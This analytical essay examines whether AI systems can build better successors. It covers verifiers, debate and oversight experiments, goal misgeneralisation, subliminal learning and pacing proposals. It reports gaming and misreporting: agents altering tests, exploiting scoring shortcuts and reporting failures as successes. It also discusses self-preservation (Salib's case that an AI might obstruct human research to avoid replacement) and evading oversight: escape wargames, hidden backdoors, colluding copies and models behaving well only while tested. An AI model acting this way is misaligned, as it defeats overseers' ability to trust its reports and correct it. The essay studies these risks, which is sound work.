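If a formal verifier such as a proof checker is sound, a system can train against it indefinitely without the verifier ever accepting a false result. However, this guarantee applies only to the exact statement in the code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it used the right factors, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is therefore true, even though the original proof was wrong.

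Bastounis and his co-authors found a similar mismatch in a much more important result, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In one step, the bound in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest bound in the Lean code needs five. The Lean code does prove the theorem, but it doesn't check the written paper. A builder that asked for a formal proof that its successor was "better" would face a harder version of this problem, because it would first have to define "better" in code.

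Execution comes next. It means running something and seeing what happens, as in software tests and benchmarks. These are reliable for what they cover, but the survey predicts that candidates will eventually game any fixed benchmark. *Veritas* (2026) reports that benchmark verifiers contain flaws even after costly expert review. The project built software that helps a model write verifiers for other agents' work. On one benchmark, the verdicts of these generated verifiers had an agreement score of 0.79 with the official ones, compared with 0.73 for the strongest alternative when both used the same model. When the generated verifiers were wrong, they mostly rejected correct solutions, which is less harmful than accepting incorrect ones for a builder that needs only one good design.

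Learned judges, the models that score other models' work, are weaker. Huyen describes experiments from 2023 in which GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10 per cent higher win rate, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25 per cent higher one. GPT-4 and Claude-1 also preferred answers of about 100 words that contained factual errors to correct answers of about 50 words. Those models are long obsolete, so the figures are weak evidence about current judges. But Huyen suggests that models favour their own answers because whatever makes a model likely to write an answer also makes it likely to rate that answer highly, and that explanation still applies. A builder may therefore overrate a successor that thinks as it does.

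A model's own confidence and its agreement with itself are the weakest signals. The survey describes an experiment called the Mirror Loop, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent, as the models increasingly reworded what they already had. A single verification step in the third round was enough to get them adding new information again. Rewarding a model for confidence can do more harm, because it most strongly reinforces the mistakes the model is surest about.

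Across these papers, the survey finds that the systems with the strongest demonstrated self-improvement are the ones with the strongest verifiers. It describes this as a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counted 45 self-improving systems published between 2022 and August 2026, and 31 of them improved against a target that a machine could check. Researchers favor tasks that are easy to check, so part of the pattern may be that more people have worked harder on those tasks. However, when Pu and colleagues removed the filter in their experiments and kept the task the same, the improvement turned into collapse. The verifier itself is therefore probably responsible for much of the improvement.

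### Judging a research direction

Choosing what to work on has no strong verifier. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* splits the problem into judging a proposed direction and coming up with one worth judging. Researchers have started to measure how well models judge proposals. The SoundnessBench benchmark contains 1,099 research proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, along with the reviewers' soundness scores. All twelve frontier models tested tended to be too optimistic, and the study concluded that they weren't yet reliable enough to screen proposals alone.

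SoundnessBench grades models against reviewers' opinions, which nobody checked against how the projects turned out. A model with better judgement than the reviewers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. The benchmark can therefore show that a model is much worse than a reviewer, but it could not easily show that a model is better.

Coming up with research directions is harder to test, because a system can improve steadily against an accurate verifier while working on a question that no longer matters, and its scores won't show this. For example, a system that builds AI might keep raising its score on a benchmark that has stopped predicting anything useful. People have this problem too, and they mostly deal with it by arguing about which questions matter.

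### Two cases from 2026

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 50 unpublished research calculations that physicists contributed from their own fields. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Nobody could guess the answers, which are numbers so that a computer can mark them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under three dollars per problem.

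Astra got several more problems wrong according to the experts' original solutions. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, they found subtle mistakes in those solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected version in every such case.

This is somewhat encouraging for a weaker tester. The experts had missed their errors while working alone, but they could find them once they knew where they and Astra disagreed. If Astra had made the same mistake, there would have been no disagreement to alert them.

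Mistakes in an answer key can lead a builder to choose the wrong successor. Suppose a builder sets 100 problems and its own answers to five of them are wrong. A successor that gets everything right scores 95, while one that repeats the builder's five mistakes and gets the rest right scores 100, so the builder picks the second. An imperfect key does little harm while the systems under test are much worse than the key, since most disagreements are then the systems' errors. As the systems improve, a growing share of the disagreements come from errors in the key, and the test starts to rank worse systems above better ones.

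Chandra and colleagues don't conclude that agents can do physics research unaided. A well-defined calculation comes late in a project, after someone has found an interesting question and a version of it that people can solve. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard, and the problems agents invent focus on details that a person might find dull. The researchers couldn't quantify this, and they acknowledge that others may have had different experiences.

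The second case comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had expanded its evaluations because scores on its existing mathematics benchmarks were too close to the maximum to show further progress. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot.

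Open problems can't be saturated in the same way, but they have no answer key. When OpenAI published 700 AI mathematical works, about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Checking the rest requires experts with time to read them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It revised 14 more. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked through thirty manuscripts in his area, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of the thirty had a Lean proof.

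Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, with some possibly serious errors among those that Lean hasn't checked. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small number, but it counts only the errors found so far. For a builder, the more important change is that checking a proof is no longer always easier than finding it. A proof that takes a model three hours to find may take a specialist weeks to read. OpenAI had noted eight months earlier, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that research-level proofs are hard to confirm without expert review. Checking is still easier for the results with Lean code, because nobody has to read the proof to know that the theorem is true.

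### Better search and wider reach

Lu (2026) points out in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* that a successor could solve more problems than its builder for two different reasons. It may be quicker at finding solutions that the builder would eventually have found, or it may solve problems that the builder could never have solved with any amount of searching.

Lu demonstrated the difference with a toy version of program repair. Each program takes eight true-or-false inputs and combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single output remains. Each of the seven junctions can be AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true), so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible programs. The repair agent has to find the one that matches a hidden target, using a verifier that marks each attempt right or wrong.

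One version of the agent tries the programs in order and needs 1,094 calls to the verifier on average, about half of the total. For the other version, each time a program fails, the verifier shows the agent an input on which the program gave the wrong output, and the agent then skips every program that would get that input wrong. This version needs 10.42 calls on average and never more than 35. Lu ran 36,864 such comparisons, including some with a smaller program and some with restricted permissions. Both versions could solve exactly the same tasks.

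The agent's permissions determine which programs it can build. If it may alter only the four junctions next to the inputs, it can build 81 of the 2,187 programs. It can't build, for example, the program that gives "true" when the first four inputs are all true or the last four are all true. That program needs an OR at the final junction, which starts as an AND and which the agent isn't allowed to change. Lu proved that no search strategy can overcome this limit, for programs of any size in the family. Allowing the agent to edit the final junction is enough to solve the problem.

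The experiment used no neural network, and it saved calls to the verifier but not total computing, because the agent still has to work through the programs it skips. It is useful because it distinguishes two kinds of improvement, and a rising score doesn't show which one has taken place. Lu also separates both kinds from the question of whether a successor that scores better in testing will be better in use, which needs its own evidence.

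Faster search can be a major improvement. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, including proofs that no person could find or read. A system that only gets better at searching can therefore go far beyond its builder, even if the checker never changes. A fixed verifier limits the system when it accepts only what the builder can already understand or has already thought of, as with a judge that marks down unfamiliar ideas.

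### Selection error

If only one change in twenty is a real improvement, a test that passes one in ten worthless changes will accept mostly worthless changes, even if it never misses a real improvement. Suppose it passes only 80 per cent of the real improvements. Out of 1,000 changes, it then passes 40 of the 50 real improvements and 95 of the 950 worthless changes, so only about 30 per cent of the changes it passes are real improvements.

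A second test of the same quality helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. It passes 32 of the 40 real improvements and nine or ten of the 95 other changes, so about 77 per cent of the changes that pass both tests are real improvements. Together the tests reject 18 of the 50 real improvements, but that doesn't matter much if the builder can easily try more changes.

Tests can share blind spots, just as copies can. If a weakness common to both tests caused 60 of the 95 false passes, all 60 pass the second test too, along with about three or four of the other 35, and only about a third of the changes that pass both tests are real. Lu's theorem on repeated checks also requires independent errors. If a randomised verifier is wrong at most one time in three on any given answer, the majority verdict of N independent runs is wrong with a probability of at most e^(−N/18),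 which is below 0.4 per cent for 101 runs. The theorem doesn't apply to 101 calls to the same AI judge if the calls tend to be wrong together.

Random error can also mislead a builder, even when its test has no systematic fault. Suppose the builder tries 100 changes that make no difference, and measures each with a random error that has a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 100 will look about 2.5 points better on average. This apparent gain grows with the number of changes tried, and reaches about 3.2 points with 1,000.

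The same noise also hides real improvements. If one of the 100 changes adds a point and the other 99 add nothing, the real improvement ranks first only about one time in twelve.

The remedy is to measure the winner again on fresh problems. Its luck doesn't carry over, so a worthless change will on average show no gain. The builder can also use longer tests. A test with 100 times as many independent problems has a tenth of the random error, so the best of 100 worthless changes then looks only a quarter of a point better. Lu sets out conditions for keeping the risk of false selection low over a long series of choices, including fresh comparisons each time and a separately justified allowance for the difference between the test and real use. But the most informative tests of an AI builder are also the most expensive. If every measurement takes a training run, the builder may not be able to afford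 a hundred fresh ones.

### Score exploitation

Score exploitation is getting a high score by some means other than doing the task well, as the program repairer did when it altered the tests. Retesting a candidate on fresh problems corrects for luck, but it doesn't help against exploitation, because a trick that works on one test will usually work on the next test of the same kind.

An AI system can exploit a loophole in a test without intending to cheat. Training and selection both favor whatever scores highest, and a candidate that uses a loophole may score higher than any that doesn't. The risk grows with the number of candidates the builder tries. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 happens to use a loophole that earns a perfect score. A builder that tries ten candidates will almost certainly miss it, while one that tries 100,000 will almost certainly find it and choose it. A verifier that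 has worked well for years can therefore fail, unchanged, when the builder gets more computing power.

The survey cites a well-known result by Gao and colleagues, who trained models against a learned judge and compared the judge's scores with a better measure of quality. At first both rose. With further optimisation, the true quality peaked and then fell, while training continued to raise the judge's score. A builder that sees only the judge's score can't tell from it when quality has started to fall.

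A more capable successor makes this worse because it is better at finding gaps in tests. The survey mentions systems that reported failures as successes when they were rewarded for finishing tasks. A builder can keep its tests secret, stop candidates from editing them, and compare several measures that a single trick is unlikely to satisfy, but these precautions address only the tricks the builder can think of. Proof checkers are much more reliable than other verifiers because a candidate can exploit little besides a badly chosen theorem.

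### Debate

A weak judge may do better with help from a system as strong as the one it is judging. In debate, two models argue for different answers to a question, and the judge reads the exchange and picks one. This relies on the assumption that false arguments are easier to expose than to defend. If a successor gives a hundred-step argument that its new design is better, and one step is wrong, its opponent can point to that step. The judge then only has to check that step instead of searching all hundred for the error.

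Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight of this kind changes as the gap in ability grows. They set language models against each other in four games, with one side as the overseer and the other trying to defeat oversight:

- In debate, the overseer judges an argument between two models.
- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating the others.
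- In the backdoor game, one model hides a malicious fault in a program and the overseer inspects the code.
- In the wargame, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the overseer plays the monitor.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" compared each model's general ability with its Elo ratings as the overseer and as the system being overseen in four games. For a system 400 Elo points above its overseer in general ability, the estimated success rate of oversight was 51.7 per cent in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in the backdoor game and 9.4 per cent in the wargame. The estimated rates were lower still for stronger systems.

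Debate comes out far ahead at 51.7 per cent, but a judge choosing between two answers would be right half the time by guessing, so this isn't much of a safeguard. More hopefully, on a set of questions about common misconceptions, stronger judges did better and stronger debaters were no harder to judge. On another set of questions, neither the judge's strength nor the debaters' made much difference. In the backdoor game, stronger models won more often mainly because more of their faulty programs worked as planned. When a program did work, the overseer was no more likely to miss the fault if a stronger model had written it.

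These results come from early-2025 models playing games. Engels and colleagues note that a model acting out an escape may behave quite differently from one that is trying to escape, and that real attacks on software are subtler than the backdoors in their study. Their debates also assumed that the two debaters would really oppose each other. Two copies of a successor might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, depending on their goals, which a test of ability doesn't measure.

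A builder can try to narrow the gap by working in stages. A trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so whether this helps depends on how much the task favours the overseer. In Engels and colleagues' model, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

where *D* is the other side's lead in skill at the game. Take a total gap of 400 points and assume that general ability carries over fully into skill at the game, for both sides. If the game favours neither side, oversight in one step succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24 per cent of the time, but both succeed only about 6 per cent of the time, so the extra stage makes things worse. If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds 50 per cent of the time and two steps together about 58 per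 cent. With four steps the figure falls back to 52 per cent, because each extra stage is another chance to fail.

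## Specifying the successor's goal and passing it on

Even with a perfect test of ability, the builder would still have to do task (c), giving the successor the intended goal. When people set an AI to build another AI, the builder's goal may differ from theirs, so we need to ask whose intention counts.

Suppose a company wants an assistant that helps its customers, but the AI building it has learned in training to aim for high customer ratings. If the builder passes on its own goal perfectly, the company gets another assistant that flatters customers to raise its ratings. The company gets what it wanted if the successor has the company's goal instead, but then the builder has failed by its own standard. Christiano's relaxed view of self-improvement assumed an agent that already shares its makers' values, so the two goals were the same. When they differ, a builder that is good at passing on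 its own goal makes the outcome worse for people.

### Why a goal is hard to write down and to confirm

Developers usually express a goal as a score. Salib describes programs that learned to play video games and lost points for getting killed. The designers wanted good play, but the programs found elaborate ways to crash the game just before they lost. DeepMind keeps a list of such cases, which had 83 entries when Salib wrote.

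Adding conditions to a goal doesn't always help. A robot whose only goal is to remove the dust from a room might take the furniture apart to look for more. If the designer forbids that, the robot might keep rechecking the room forever, because there is always a small chance that it missed a speck.

Even with a well-chosen score, a system can learn to pursue something else. In an experiment Salib describes, an AI in a virtual world needed a key for each chest, and its score counted only the chests it opened. In training there were always more chests than keys, so every key let it open another chest. The researchers then moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that matches the score in training but not elsewhere.

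More testing in the original world would not have revealed the problem. With five chests and three keys, a system that wants only open chests and one that also wants keys will both pick up three keys and open three chests. To tell them apart, a tester has to suspect that the AI likes keys and then build a world with more keys than chests. Nobody can list all the goals that would fit a general-purpose successor's behaviour in training. A successor that understands its situation is even harder to test, because if its goal differs from the intended one, it has a reason to behave as intended until the builder approves it. Recent models more often show signs of knowing that they are being tested.

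Salib thinks misgeneralisation is the likely default because many goals earn reward in training, and concrete ones are easier to plan around. A person can decide what to do in the morning by thinking about food, but not by thinking about how many descendants to have. This is a good reason to expect some mismatch between the score and the learned goal, but we can't infer from it how large the mismatch will be. It may be only partial, as with the AI that collected too many keys but still opened the chests.

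### Salib's argument that AI would decline to improve itself

If goals are this hard to pass on, a builder with goals of its own may not want a successor. Salib, whose paper dates from May 2024, takes the standard argument that superhuman AI endangers people and applies it to an AI that is considering whether to improve itself. He uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act. The argument is:

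1. A highly capable system can have almost any goal.
2. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to protect itself and to gain power and resources.
3. Giving a more capable system the goal one wants is about as hard for an AI as it is for people.
4. So an AI that makes a more capable successor risks making a rival that it can't control.
5. An AI that could improve itself would understand this.
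6. So it would not improve itself until it knew how to give a successor its own goal.

Salib defends the third premise against the objection that an AI's score is code, which the AI could copy into its successor. In his example, an AI's score counts the paper clips that the AI makes. A successor with its own copy of the score would earn credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, so the two systems would compete for steel.

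The AI could instead connect itself and its successor to one shared score, but it may not have learned to care about the score. Perhaps it learned to value bending metal, because that was how it earned its rewards. The successor might discover that casting is faster and learn to value casting. The factory would then produce more paper clips, but the original AI would think its successor was wasting metal. The original AI can't copy the value it places on bending into a new network, because that value is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

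For the fifth premise, Salib compares the difficulty of three abilities: recognising the danger, improving AI, and giving an improved AI the intended goal (alignment). Most people can understand the danger, few can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He expects AI systems to acquire these abilities in the same order, so he predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

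If alignment were easier than self-improvement, an AI would have no reason to pause. Salib finds this case reassuring too, because people would probably solve alignment as well. However, an AI that has learned to give successors its own goal has no particular reason to give them ours. Some goals may also be easier to pass on than others. An AI whose only goal is to make paper clips might find it fairly easy to check that its successor has the same goal, while one with a complicated set of human values would have to be more careful. The paper clip AI could therefore have less reason to pause, even though people would be more eager to stop it.

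### Replies to Salib

An AI has a clear advantage over people because it can copy itself exactly. The copy has the same learned goal, even if nobody can read it. Salib replies that copies may still compete if each wants to be the one that bends the metal, and that large organisations often act in ways that none of their members intended. An AI could reduce both risks by giving each copy a single task and deleting the copy afterwards. Many copies can do much more research than one, so an AI could gain a lot from copying itself before it had to retrain anything.

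The AI could also begin with changes that seem unlikely to affect its goal, such as faster chips or better search tools. Salib accepts that faster hardware is less risky, but he points out that building it might require a chip factory, which people would probably notice. He adds that a mind running at a very different speed might come to behave differently. To change the network itself, the AI could make a small change, compare the new version with the old and keep a backup. The old version would need to stay in charge during the comparison, because a new version with a different goal would not want to change back.

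The argument requires only that an AI care about its goal, so another reply, that an AI may not care about its own survival, weakens it less than it seems to. Salib allows that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a successor that shared its highest priorities.

But developers will probably replace the AI anyway. Salib notes that they tend to stop running old models when they have better ones, and takes this as a reason for an AI to obstruct human research. It could equally be a reason for the AI to build its own replacement. If a successor built by people has a 20 per cent chance of sharing the AI's goal, and one built by the AI has a 60 per cent chance, the AI is better off building it.

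The most practical reply is that the builder may simply follow instructions. Developers train models to carry out assigned tasks, which can include AI research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that frontier models already help develop their successors. Salib excludes AI tools that have no model of their own goals because he is responding to the classic picture of a rational agent that improves itself to get what it wants. His conclusion could be right about such an agent but have little bearing on a system that works on whatever its developers ask for.

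Finally, a builder might go ahead because it is careless or fears that a competitor will go first. Many people already build AI despite believing it could be catastrophic. Salib suggests that AI systems could coordinate better than people, for example by showing one another their code, although he admits that the relevant code may be hard to read. Any pause would also have to include nearly every capable builder. If each of ten builders independently had a 90 per cent chance of declining to build a successor, the chance that all ten declined would be about 35 per cent.

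Given these replies, Salib's argument is a plausible reason for some AI systems to hesitate, but not a good reason to expect progress to stop at human level.

### A more able successor with the wrong goal

Even if the third premise of the self-improvement objection is completely right, and no human-level builder can reliably give a successor the intended goal, the builder could still make a more able system, as it did with the software repairer that altered tests.

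Task (c) therefore matters only if a reliable builder has to produce what it intended. Someone who predicts only that superhuman AI will arrive can accept that goals are hard to pass on. To dispute that prediction, an objector has to argue that better designs are hard to find and recognise.

A successor with the wrong goal could occasionally stop a chain of improvements, for example by refusing to design the next system or by designing it badly on purpose. But a builder that scores its candidates on how well they design AI will tend to discard those that refuse. A successor that sabotaged its work only after the tests would be a more serious obstacle, although its developers could still go back to the previous model and try again.

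The other way the premise could prevent superhuman AI is by changing people's decisions. If developers believe they can't control a successor's goals, they may decide not to build it, or to wait. But that requires them to take the premise seriously and act on it. The difficulty of passing on a goal is therefore a much better argument for caution than for believing superhuman AI won't come. How much caution it calls for depends partly on how well goals and other traits pass between models in practice, which researchers have studied in experiments.

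### Weak-to-strong generalisation

People who want to give a goal to a superhuman successor will have to teach it with judgements that are sometimes wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a version of this problem at OpenAI in which a small language model took the place of the people:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
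2. They trained a much larger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

They then measured how much of the gap between the small model and the large model's best performance the weak labels had closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (best performance − weak teacher)

For instance, if the weak teacher gets 60 per cent right, the student gets 70, and the best possible result is 80, then the student has recovered half the gap. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

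When a model about as able as GPT-2 labelled language tasks for GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the gap. When Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80 per cent. The student could outdo its teacher because it knew a lot from its earlier training. The labels only had to indicate which task to do, and a student that understands the task may find the right answers easier to learn than the teacher's mistakes.

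The method worked less well for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task that most resembles passing on a goal. Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons why the real problem may be harder. A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, so it might learn to reproduce our mistakes instead of avoiding them. Also, their large model's training data already included examples of the human-level performance they were trying to bring out, but nobody has written superhuman-level text for a future model to be trained on.

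Later theoretical work supports the worry about copying mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the quality of the weak teacher and the way the student trains. It recommends against training the student too long on weak labels, because the student then starts to fit their errors.

By 2026, AI systems were doing this research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments and share their findings. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion, and the task was again to predict which chat replies people prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The Claude agents recovered 97 per cent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

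Their best method also recovered 94 per cent of the gap on a mathematics task and 47 per cent on a coding task. Their second-best method recovered 75 per cent on the mathematics task but made the coding results worse.

Another of their successful methods estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples, then uses the strong model's predictions to correct the teacher's labels. When Wen and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They found that the model's initial predictions on this data were too weak to correct many labels, and suspected there was a better way to elicit them.

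The agents also had help that a real builder would lack, because they could submit unlimited attempts to a scoring program that held the correct labels. The student never trained on those labels, but the agents used the scores to decide which methods to pursue. With a superhuman successor, nobody would have the correct labels, so nobody could tell the method that recovered 97 per cent of the gap from the one that recovered 23 per cent.

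Some agents also gamed the score. Anthropic reports that on mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Another was supposed to have the student predict whether code was correct, but it ran the code and read off the result. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. A builder asked to pass on people's goal could exploit the measure of success in the same way.

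In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks that measure common faults such as deception and flattery. This is closer to the real task, but a benchmark measures only how a model behaves while it is being tested.

### Subliminal learning

A teacher model can pass on traits that nobody meant it to teach, as Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except numbers and punctuation, then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. The student became much more likely to choose the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

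In their fuller account, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the rate rose from 12 per cent to over 60 per cent. Their other experiments show that training data can pass a safety screen and still harm a model's goals. They trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which made it give harmful answers on many unrelated subjects. This model wrote number lists, and the researchers deleted numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the lists gave harmful answers to about 10 per cent of neutral questions, roughly ten times as often as students of harmless teachers. When the harmful model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the figure was about 8 per cent, even though the researchers had kept only correct solutions with no sign of bad intent.

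Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. As a much simplified example, consider a network with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, whose output for some irrelevant input is 2*a* + *b*. Suppose training the teacher to like owls raises *a* by 0.1, which raises this output by 0.2. The student starts with the original *a* and *b* and is trained only to match the teacher's new output. Training changes each number in proportion to its effect on the output, so *a* rises by 0.08 and *b* by 0.04. The student has now made most of the change that made the teacher like owls, without seeing any data about owls.

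According to the theorem, if the student and teacher start from the same numbers, a small enough step of imitation never moves the student away from the change that training made in the teacher, whatever data the student imitates. The theorem doesn't apply to two networks with different starting points, because they use their numbers differently. In the experiments, traits passed reliably only between models with the same or closely matched origins.

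Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original network unchanged and learning a small correction to it. They found that the effect was strongest for corrections of intermediate size and disappeared when they retrained the whole network. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when these matched its training instructions, but in only 13 per cent when the researchers left them out, slightly above the 9 per cent before training.

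However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the effect doesn't require LoRA and that traits can pass between models with different starting numbers, training data, size or design. That conflicts with *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), in which a liking for cats, dogs and tigers failed to pass between two model families in either direction. The conflict may be partly because the first study used models that had only learned to predict text, not finished chatbots. For now, a builder can't assume that a trait will or won't pass to its successor.

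Abilities can pass in this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and a student with the same origin became better at counting letters by training on the answers. The student remained far below its teacher, and a student from another model family did not improve. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a teacher can also pass on a trait without writing the training data, through the scores it gives to the student's work.

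These results weaken Salib's third premise a little, because they show that an AI can pass on a learned trait without being able to read it, which people can't do with their own values. But a student that picks up a harmful teacher's behaviour in 10 per cent of its answers has not reliably inherited the teacher's goal. Nature Asia notes that the researchers considered traits like a favourite animal simplistic and left open how more complex traits would be passed on.

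The results are mostly bad for people who rely on an AI builder. If the builder has a hidden fault, its successor may acquire some of it from data that look harmless, and checking the data won't be enough to prevent this. Developers can lower the risk by recording which models wrote or graded the training data, and by using models of different origins for that work.

### Waiting between generations

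Before developers let a new model help build the next one, they can test it, let outsiders examine it and allow time to act on the findings. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, set out principles for a law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

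Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei distinguishes AI that assists human developers from AI that builds its successor without human involvement. Under the laws he proposes, a company with a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. Companies would have to assess the risks when they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, not just when they release it, and regulators could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk.

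Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a much shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models' abilities. It calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

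Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations would be enough to reach a dangerous level of ability. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about a year to a year and a half. The real delay would probably be shorter, because people and older models could continue the research during the waits.

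The usefulness of a wait depends on what developers do with it. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 tasks and testers can check 10,000 tasks a day, they have about a 75 per cent chance of seeing the fault within 14 days and are almost certain to see it within 90. But if the model misbehaves only when nobody is testing it, testers will find nothing in 90 days of the same tests. Developers would have to use the time differently, for example by studying the model's internal workings or watching how it behaves in real but limited work.

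Outside examiners could help if they have enough access and someone has to act on their findings. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of Amodei's proposals but doubts that the tests and risk reports would constrain companies much, since a company that wanted to game them probably could. He also reports that AI companies have not given the evaluators who work inside them all the access they promised. Under another of Amodei's proposals, a regulator could block a model that passes a set level of ability unless its safety has improved to match. The delay would then depend on evidence instead of a fixed schedule, but the regulator would still need a way to find out what the model's goal is.

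## Compounding gains and compounding errors over many generations

Häggström assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would bring a dangerous level of ability. Whether six is enough depends on how much each generation improves on the last. The size of these gains matters for the self-improvement objection because the most common reply is that the first gain can be small. On this view, if a human-level AI makes a successor only slightly better than itself, that successor will be slightly better at making the next one, and the gains will compound into something clearly superhuman.

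### The proportionality thesis

The argument for compounding gains relies on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, a system that builds a successor 10 per cent better than itself has built one that can do the same. At that rate, the latest system is about 6.7 times as able as the first after 20 generations, and more than 100 times as able after 49.

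Chalmers listed several ways the thesis could fail. There may be an upper limit to intelligence not far above us, though he thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach it. More intelligent systems may not be better designers. The gains may also shrink with each generation, which he considered perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. In his example, a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded over any number of generations, these gains never total more than about 21 per cent.

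But gains can shrink more slowly than that. If each gain were 95 per cent as large as the one before, the total would approach a sevenfold increase. An opponent therefore has to show that gains shrink quickly.

The percentages also depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers pointed out that if the argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as its logarithm. He therefore restricted the argument to measures that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent". The restriction is reasonable, but there is still no agreed way to check whether a gain was proportionate.

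His evidence for the thesis was brief. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so the example concerns design skill, not intelligence. It also isn't obvious that the difference in design skill was small, or that Turing's machines had any design skill to pass on. These replies seem right. They leave the thesis with little support, though they don't show that it is false.

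Chalmers's fallback argument was that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had set out the argument from speed in 1985. Suppose computer designers double the speed of computers every two years, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits rule out infinitely many doublings, but the process could speed up a great deal before reaching them.

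### Why gains might shrink

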